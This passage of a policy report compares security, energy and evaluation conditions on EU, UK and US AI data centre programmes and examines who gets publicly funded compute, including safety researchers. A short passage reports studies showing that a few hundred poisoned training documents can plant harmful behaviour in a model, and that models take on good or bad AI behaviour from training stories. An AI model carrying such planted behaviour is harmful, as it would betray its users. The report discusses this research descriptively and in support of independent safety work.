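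One provision of the order may discourage agencies from attaching conditions to funding. Financial help doesn't trigger a federal environmental review if the agency lacks substantial control over how the recipient uses it, and the order presumes the agency lacks that control when the help covers less than half of a project's cost. If an agency used a grant to dictate what happened inside a data centre, opponents could argue that it did have substantial control.

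The Trump administration's work on data centre security has focused on the government's own needs. Morgan Lewis' *America's AI Action Plan Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout* (2025) describes a plan for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies. For commercial models, the administration prefers voluntary cooperation. According to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, Trump's June 2026 order on AI security expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for models. A lease condition differs from a licence because a developer could still build on private land, but it would fit poorly with that policy.

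### What the awards of 2026 contain

Between September and the end of October 2025, the Energy Department invited proposals for sites in Idaho, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, at Savannah River in South Carolina and at Paducah in Kentucky, according to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-Located Power*. Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, so these competitions did not test whether companies would accept its terms.

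The stated criteria mostly concerned whether a project could succeed. American Nuclear Society's *DOE seeks proposals for AI data centers at Paducah* lists technological readiness, financial viability and a detailed plan for permits. World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River* reports that private partners would build and operate the facilities at that site, where the government offered ten tracts covering 3,103 acres. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) included a draft lease for Oak Ridge, but by August 2026 the department was no longer accepting proposals there, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

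Paducah is the largest award of the summer. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose Brookfield, an investment firm, to develop and operate a 1.8 GW campus on the site of a closed uranium enrichment plant. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date for construction. NextEra, an energy company, will build 2 GW of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of battery storage. The project is supposed to generate more electricity than the campus needs and send the surplus to the regional grid.

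The announced terms almost all concern energy and money. State regulators must approve the power agreement, and the department presents the project as consistent with Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep data centres from raising other customers' bills. The announcement contains no conditions on model security, model evaluation or who may rent the computers.

ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) reports that the department had already announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), part of the Energy Department, announced that it had chosen the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data centre at Savannah River. The published terms there also concern power. MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project* describes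 about 2 GW of on-site generation that would start with gas, move to nuclear and not raise electricity costs.

The final leases could contain security clauses that the department hasn't announced, and a former nuclear site may have guards and fences that an ordinary business park lacks. But other governments can't copy clauses they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether anyone enforces them.

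Paducah also provides some evidence that the bargain can work. The government asked for a project that wouldn't push up other people's electricity bills, and the companies offered a power station larger than the campus needs. They had their own reasons, since the data centre needs the power and NextEra can sell the surplus. The government apparently didn't ask for conditions on evaluation, so their absence doesn't show that developers would have refused them.

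### The conditions side by side

The table compares what each programme asks of operators. "None announced" means that the public terms contain no such condition.

| Programme | Energy | Security | User screening | Model evaluation | Reporting | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU acceleration zones | countries may set limits, using common indicators | none | none | none | energy and water, under an existing EU scheme | the zone rules aren't law yet |
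| EU gigafactories | operator pays for its own supply | EU-controlled coordinator, critical tasks in the EU, extra protection for sensitive work | all users, with prior approval for some foreign customers | none | types of users and how the operator screens them | yes, once consortia sign |
| UK AI Growth Zones | at least 500 MW by 2030 | none | none | none | none | no, only criteria for entry |
| UK Data Centre Covenant | site draws at most 1.3 times its computing power | national security test | no separate test | no separate test | yearly energy and water use | only for "strategic" sites |
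| US order of January 2025 | new clean power, matched hourly | federal standards that cover model weights | investors and others involved | agreement with the AI Safety Institute | sources of investment | no, revoked in July 2025 |
| US awards of 2026 | new generation on or near the site | none announced | none announced | none announced | none announced | depends on final leases and, at Paducah, state approval |

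The AI Act also applies to models on the EU market, wherever they run. Among the programmes still in force or under way, the gigafactories have the strictest conditions on users. They are also the only ones in which the state buys a large amount of computing time, and a paying customer can ask for more than a permit office can. Biden's order is the only entry in the table with a condition on model evaluation.

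### Could operators simply go elsewhere?

An operator will accept conditions only if they cost less than the benefit is worth. The Commission's forecast that CADA would raise the annual return on a data centre by 0.84 percentage points gives a rough estimate of that limit in Europe. On a 100 MW AI site costing $3.8 billion, the increase is worth about $32 million a year. That would pay for more than 100 security specialists at $250,000 each, so the conditions could be substantial. The developer would also do better outside the zone if the conditions delayed the site by as long as the zone saved.

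A government could ask for much more if it offered early access to electricity. A developer facing a seven-year wait in Frankfurt might accept almost any reasonable security rule to get connected in two years. But CADA's zones don't guarantee a connection, and the UK expects applicants to show that they have power before it designates a zone. At Paducah, the companies are building the power station themselves, and the federal government mainly contributes land that already has transmission lines, water and fibre.

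American developers can now get faster permits without using federal land. In April 2026 a data centre in Richmond became the first to enter FAST-41, a federal programme that coordinates agencies' permit timetables, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way*. If the government added strict conditions to leases of federal land but kept FAST-41 open to projects elsewhere, companies that disliked the conditions could build on other land and still use the programme.

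AI companies that move abroad can still face American security requirements. The Institute for Progress worried in 2025 that the Gulf states would attract American AI companies, but the licences that let G42 and Humain import Nvidia chips came with security and reporting requirements. On the published terms, chips in Abu Dhabi are subject to more security conditions than chips at Paducah. Export licences are a stronger tool for imposing such conditions than faster permits, because a data centre can do without a faster permit but not without chips.

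Strict security could also help European operators get advanced chips. The Centre for Future Generations wants the EU to adopt technology that confirms where a chip is, and to offer that assurance to Washington in return for better access. Shamir and Negele also expect good security to help with access. An operator in a strict zone might then get chips that a competitor with weaker security couldn't, which would be worth far more than getting permits a few months sooner. This benefit would depend on the United States keeping its side of the deal, and American chip rules have changed several times since 2023.

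EU countries could undercut each other's requirements. If Finland required level 3 and Sweden required nothing, a developer that wanted cheap northern electricity could choose Sweden. A common minimum in CADA would prevent this, but the Commission's text doesn't include one.

### Does a site condition reach the tenant?

At Paducah, the government's main partner is Brookfield, an investment firm rather than an AI developer. If Brookfield leases a building to a cloud company, which then rents the chips to a developer in San Francisco, the government has a contract only with Brookfield. Brookfield can guard the doors and check deliveries, but the developer decides who may access the model's weights and what the model may do.

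The government could require Brookfield to put the same conditions into its contract with the cloud company, which would have to pass them on to the developer. US defence contractors already pass security rules on to their subcontractors this way. This is harder with a public cloud, where thousands of customers may share the machines and few train anything important. A sensible clause would apply only to customers who use more than a certain amount of compute.

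Biden's order partly anticipated this problem. It allowed one company to own a site and another to operate it, and it required the evaluation agreement to cover any model run or stored there, including a tenant's. But the owner or operator had to sign the agreement, and neither can hand over a model that belongs to someone else. The operator would have needed a clause allowing evaluation in every large customer's contract, and the order didn't specify one.

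Site conditions are also limited because a contract with a landlord can't secure copies of the weights kept elsewhere. A developer usually keeps copies in several places, for research and for serving customers. If one copy is in a zone at level 4 and another is in an ordinary data centre at level 2, a thief will go for the second. Test results, however, apply to all identical copies of a model. A site condition can therefore be a reasonable way to get access for testing, but it is a poor way to protect the weights unless the developer promises to apply the same standard everywhere.

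### Who would enforce the conditions?

The two European proposals would approve a project automatically if officials missed the deadline. The Centre for Future Generations points to Spain, where a 2022 decree simplified environmental reviews for some renewable energy projects and, by one estimate, halved permit times. But officials can check the plans for a solar farm against a list of requirements before anyone builds it. A data centre's security depends on its staff, software and daily practices, most of which don't exist when the company applies for a building permit. Automatic approval makes sense for construction, but permission to train or store frontier models should come later, after an inspection.

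Shamir and Negele propose yearly security assessments for the leading sites. The results would go either to the authority in EuroHPC that approves the zones or to the EU's AI Office, which would need more money and technical staff. The AI Office looks like the better choice, because an authority whose main task is to approve data centres within 120 days would have a reason to overlook faults in the ones it had approved. The American departments face the same conflict when they act as both promoter and landlord.

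The state also loses leverage once the building is finished, because the operator already has its permit and few ministers would close a $100 billion campus over a failed audit. Smaller penalties are more believable. The Institute for Progress cites the CHIPS Act, the American subsidy programme for chip factories, under which the government can require regular security reports and take money back from companies that break the rules. Under a phased lease, like the one Amentum is negotiating at Savannah River, the government could withhold land for the next phase if the operator had not met its obligations in the last. In the gigafactory programme, public buyers pay in instalments over five years, so they could hold back money in a dispute if their contracts allowed it.

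### Weak conditions as a precedent

Supporters of the bargain can reply that the first conditions don't have to be strong. Once operators are used to a yearly inspection, a government can make it stricter more easily than it could introduce a new one. American subsidy programmes offer some support for this. In 2009 the government required companies that received grants for modernising the grid to have cybersecurity plans. It later asked grant recipients to align with specific national standards, and the CHIPS Act added limits on expanding in China and let the government recover money. Even requiring operators to name their largest tenants would give officials a list of companies to question, which they don't have at most sites today.

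How long a precedent lasts depends on where the government writes it down. Biden's conditions lasted six months because they existed only in an order that the next president could revoke. If a department had already put them into a signed lease, the operator would probably still have to follow them, unless the new government renegotiated the lease.

But a long lease also protects weak terms. An operator that agreed in 2026 to guards and a fence can refuse a request for model testing in 2030 by pointing to its contract. Governments that start with light conditions should reserve the right to revise them, for example when a site expands or replaces its chips. Without such a clause, Paducah could set a bad precedent, because the next developer seeking federal land can point to a $100 billion project with no published conditions on its models and ask for the same terms.

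## Who gets to use publicly funded compute?

A government that owns computers, or buys time on them, can choose who uses them. This matters because universities, small firms, public bodies and independent safety researchers can't afford frontier-scale compute. The Institute for Progress estimates a price of $45,000 per chip, so even a cluster of 1,000 chips would cost $45 million.

One argument for public access is that more kinds of people could build AI. Commercial developers have little reason to perfect a model's Welsh, but researchers at University College London used Isambard-AI, the UK's main public AI machine, to train a model that supports Welsh and Scottish Gaelic. Another argument is that more people could check AI. If only commercial developers have enough computing power to study large models, the public has to rely on what they choose to investigate and publish.

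Sastry and colleagues described in 2024 how rising costs had pushed university researchers out of large-scale AI work. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs Isambard-AI, goes further in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's podcast *Node to Node*, saying that the UK couldn't train a large language model before it had the machine. Researchers could have rented chips from a cloud company, but most of them lacked the money.

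The EU and the UK mostly buy machines and give away computing time on them. The US National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in 2024, combines time on government machines with contributions from technology companies. India's government pays part of the hourly price of renting chips in privately owned data centres.

### The EU's AI factories

EuroHPC measures most AI awards in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025), written for the think tank interface, describes three routes through which companies can apply. Playground access gives beginners part of a machine within two working days. The fast lane offers up to 50,000 GPU hours over at most three months, with a decision in four working days. Larger requests take ten working days, but this route has cut-off dates, according to LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in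 Finland, so a company may have to wait for the next one. Start-ups and smaller firms working on AI pay nothing, while other industrial users can pay by the hour.

The fast lane's 50,000 hours would keep about 23 chips running for three months. That is enough to adapt an existing model to a company's needs, but far too little to train a large one.

Researchers generally wait longer than companies. According to EuroHPC's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), peer review takes one month for scientific AI projects, four months for regular supercomputing projects and six months for the largest ones. The largest projects have only two deadlines a year. A team that just missed one could wait almost a year for an answer, and the model it planned to study might be out of date by then.

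EuroHPC's *AI Factories Update* (2026) reports that the programme awarded about 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects between December 2021 and January 2026, an average of about 62,000 per project. A node is a whole server, and two-thirds of EuroHPC's nodes had no GPUs. The total also includes work such as climate simulation, so it is a poor measure of access to AI compute. The update does not give a separate total for the AI factories, a utilisation rate or a success rate.

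It would be early to judge the factories by such figures. In January 2026, six of the 19 were temporarily offering older machines and ten were waiting for new ones. The other three depended on JUPITER, which was about to enter full production; a Greek machine that engineers were still installing; and France's Alice Recoque, which EuroHPC was still procuring.

Companies and researchers can train useful models on public supercomputers. The Latvian company Tilde used LUMI and JUPITER to train a language model with more than 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Swiss researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano that isn't one of the EU's AI factories.

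Lemke and Schneider conclude that the factories suit research and medium-sized models better than commercial AI. A company can use one to build a prototype, but a cloud company will sell it access to thousands more chips when demand for its product grows. The factories' partners also come mostly from research. Of the first 13 factories, only slightly more than half had a partner from the private sector or one that supports companies, and just three offered contact with funders.

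### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK also has separate routes for beginners, small firms and large projects. The table combines the limits in the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* with those for two newer schemes, the *Cloud access call* (2026) and the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* describes the fund.

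| Route | Who it is for | Largest award | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | 10,000 GPU hours | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 GPU hours | 3 months |
| AI Open Access | projects in the government's priority areas for science | 1.4 million GPU hours | 6 or 12 months |
| Sovereign AI | companies in the fund's portfolio | 1 million GPU hours | not specified |
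| Cloud pilot | small and medium-sized firms | £400,000 of cloud credits | not specified |

A company backed by the Sovereign AI fund can get 50 times as much compute as one that uses Rapid Access. The fund selects applicants partly for their strategic relevance to the UK and their potential to grow. Choosing companies this way is closer to industrial policy than to widening access, although it can do both when the company is small.

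The largest open competition closed in July 2026 and offered up to 8 million GPU hours, according to the *AI open access call* (2026). That is about 17% of what Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply in a year of running continuously. Six awards of the maximum size would exceed the 8 million hours. Successful projects could start in late August, just over five weeks after the deadline, which is much faster than EuroHPC's route for its largest projects.

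Applicants to the call review up to five rival proposals each, and anyone who doesn't finish their reviews on time is disqualified. The organisers sort proposals into three tiers and serve the top tier first. They use a partly random draw to choose among middle-tier proposals, and among top-tier ones if necessary. This saves time and avoids ranking proposals of similar quality, which reviewers can't do reliably, but it makes access hard to plan around. The government may also pause a project's access to make room for high-priority work or urgent national needs.

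Companies that receive free computing still have to fund part of the project, because subsidy rules limit how much of its cost the award can cover. For a small firm doing experimental development, the limit is 45%. If its GPU hours were worth £100,000, the whole project would have to cost at least £222,000, and the firm would have to find the other £122,000. Universities don't have to meet this condition.

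Even the largest award is far too small to train a frontier model. In the 1.4 million chip-hours awarded, H100-class chips running at a third of their peak speed would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁴ 8-bit operations, a third of the EU's compute threshold for models with systemic risk. All of Isambard-AI would need about a month to reach that threshold.

Demand has grown quickly. According to a minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), more than 350 projects were running on Isambard-AI in January, which works out at about 16 chips each. By its first anniversary in the summer, the machine had supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* reports that one financial forecasting project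 used 50,000 GPU hours to build over 600 models from the data of 94 countries. The models the team trained on financial data made better forecasts than general-purpose ones.

McIntosh-Smith says in the podcast that the machine is now "full all the time" and that every call attracts far more applications than it can satisfy. He doesn't give a utilisation rate or the share of applicants who succeed. "Full" could mean that users have booked all the chips, even if some are idle.

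DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) invites organisations to host a new £750 million machine, with a first phase in early 2028 and full service in the 2029–30 financial year. The department will keep control of who can use it. Much of the money will go on hardware for inference, which suits researchers who want to run AI agents more than those who want to train models.

### Frontier AI priority projects under CADA

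Small awards spread access widely but will never add up to a frontier model. In Articles 8 and 9 of CADA, the European Commission proposes to concentrate some public compute on "frontier AI priority projects". The Commission would choose them through open calls, and each project would have to meet three conditions:

- It is a pioneering project that supports and scales up frontier AI technologies.
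- At least three member states take part, through a European digital infrastructure consortium (a legal body for joint projects between countries) or another entity eligible for EU funding.
- Those member states pool computing time and other resources for it.

The EU would then at least match the computing time that member states contributed, as long as it had enough available in its own share of EuroHPC time.

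Suppose three governments pool 30 million GPU hours and the EU adds another 30 million. Running at a third of full speed, H100-class chips would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in those 60 million hours, more than 40 times what the largest British award allows. The same hours could instead support 1,200 projects of 50,000 hours each, all far below frontier scale.

JUPITER's roughly 24,000 chips could supply about 210 million chip-hours a year. The EU paid half of the purchase budget for EuroHPC's exascale programme, so a fair guess is that it controls half of JUPITER's time, or 105 million chip-hours. Matching 30 million would take 29% of that, and 100 million would take nearly all of it. The EU also has time on other machines, but a single large training run can't easily be split between them.

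Articles 8 and 9 don't cap the amount the EU must match. Their main limit is the phrase "to the extent that sufficient AI computing capacity is available", and it isn't clear whether capacity counts as available before or after other users have had their share. EuroHPC's access policy would have to settle this. If priority projects came first, each hour a few governments pooled would take an hour from the EU's share, which researchers in countries without a large machine of their own depend on most.

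Users outside the priority projects would have a weaker claim to compute. The EU and its member states "shall ensure" enough compute for priority projects, within available capacity, but need only "endeavour" to provide it for industrial innovation, physical AI (such as robots) and public sector projects. Article 9 doesn't mention academic research or independent evaluation of AI. A recital protects projects that already have an allocation, but not those that apply later. Researchers could still use EuroHPC's ordinary routes, but they would compete for fewer hours, at least until the gigafactories open.

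### Compute for people who check AI

Neither EuroHPC nor the British government appears to publish the share of its computing time that goes to AI safety, evaluation or audit. Information about individual institutions and projects is better, and most of it is British.

The UK's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public compute. The £1.5 billion is the value of the machines and programmes it can draw on, not money it can spend, and some of the machines haven't been built yet. The institute doesn't say how many GPU hours it receives. Priority probably matters more than a fixed quota, because a new model may need urgent testing when Isambard-AI is full.

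Two of the institute's projects on the machine required researchers to train models themselves, which an outside tester can't do by sending questions to a commercial chatbot. In one, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers found that an attacker could "poison" a model by planting just a few hundred harmful documents in its training data. In the other, researchers trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well or badly, and the models tended to take on the behaviour in the stories.

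Independent groups can get time on Isambard-AI too, but sometimes only through the AI Security Institute. In the acknowledgements of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers at the non-profit Geodesic Research write that their work was possible "only by the generous support" of the institute, which gave them access to the machine. They also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate data and grade results. Relying on this support would be awkward for a group that wanted to criticise any of the three organisations, though it doesn't mean that anyone influenced the findings.

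The ordinary British routes are not an obvious fit for safety work. Safety isn't one of AI Open Access's six priority areas, which include fusion energy and medical research, though some safety projects could qualify as research on AI methods. Sovereign AI includes "trust & assurance" among its focus areas, but it is for companies. The Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute runs with other funders, is a better match. Its grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and it can add credits for cloud computing and commercial models.

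In the EU, EuroHPC's overviews list cybersecurity among the AI factories' strategic sectors but not AI safety, and they describe no access route specifically for evaluators. The list is open-ended, so researchers could still submit a safety project as ordinary science.

Setting aside a small share for independent checking would take little computing time from other users. One per cent of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity is about 477,000 GPU hours, enough for nine projects the size of the financial forecasting one. A separate panel could award this time, so that researchers wouldn't need approval from the institute whose methods they might question. Researchers could use public chips to study open-weight models or train small ones, but not to examine a developer's private weights.

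### Is compute what users lack?

A common objection to public compute is that most users need something else more. A hospital may have data it can't legally share, and a manufacturer may have no staff who know how to train a model. Lemke and Schneider argue that subsidised machines alone won't produce commercial innovation, and that AI factories are more likely to succeed near existing pools of AI talent. The Commission's own figures on the shortage of AI specialists support this argument.

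The usual evidence of need, that every British call for compute is oversubscribed, is weak because people will apply for almost anything valuable that is free. The requirement that companies pay part of a project's cost is a better test, since a firm with no real use for the chips would be reluctant to spend £122,000 of its own money. But salaries may make up much of that sum, and the firm might have paid them anyway.

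British officials also try to select applicants who are short of compute. Applicants to AI Open Access must show that they have used GPUs before and that their research can't progress without more of them. Winners are therefore likely to be able to use their hours well, but the scheme does little for an organisation that has never trained a model. The machine could be fully used even if most British companies need staff and data before they need compute.

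The needs for compute and technical help are partly complementary. The cloud pilot provides software engineers to projects that need them, and the AI factories offer training and advice along with their machines. A small firm just starting out may benefit more from a few weeks with an engineer than from another 10,000 GPU hours, while an experienced safety group that wants to repeat a training run with different data may benefit more from the GPU hours.

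### Would cloud credits be cheaper?

Instead of buying a supercomputer, a government could pay users' cloud bills. Isambard-AI cost £225 million and has a planned life of five years. If all its chips ran without a break, they would supply about 239 million GPU hours at £0.94 each. If they were busy 70% of the time, each useful hour would cost £1.35. The University of Bristol doesn't say what the £225 million covers, so electricity and staff may cost extra.

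At a cloud price of £2 per hour, the public machine would be cheaper if it was busy at least about half the time. At £1.20, that rises to nearly 80%. The machine is therefore probably good value if it is well used, but not if it sits idle. Cloud prices also tend to fall as newer chips arrive, while the government has already paid for its older ones.

Credits also reach users in weeks rather than years, and let them choose newer chips or rent a large number for a few days. The UK is trying them out in its cloud pilot, which aimed to give about 20 small firms up to £400,000 each in credits. Firms had one week in July 2026 to apply, with a ballot planned if too many did. The credits would cost at most about £8 million in total, under 4% of the price of Isambard-AI. The government will survey both successful and unsuccessful applicants to see what difference the credits made.

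However, credits tie users more closely to the large, mostly foreign cloud companies. This matters for projects such as the one on Isambard-AI that uses patients' blood tests to study Alzheimer's disease. India's subsidies for privately owned chips avoid part of this problem if domestic companies own the chips.

Credits make the most sense for small firms with short or unpredictable projects, and for anyone who can't wait until 2028. A public machine is better for sensitive data and for steady research that will keep the chips in use. Unlike credits, it also lets the government clear space at once for an urgent test of a new model.
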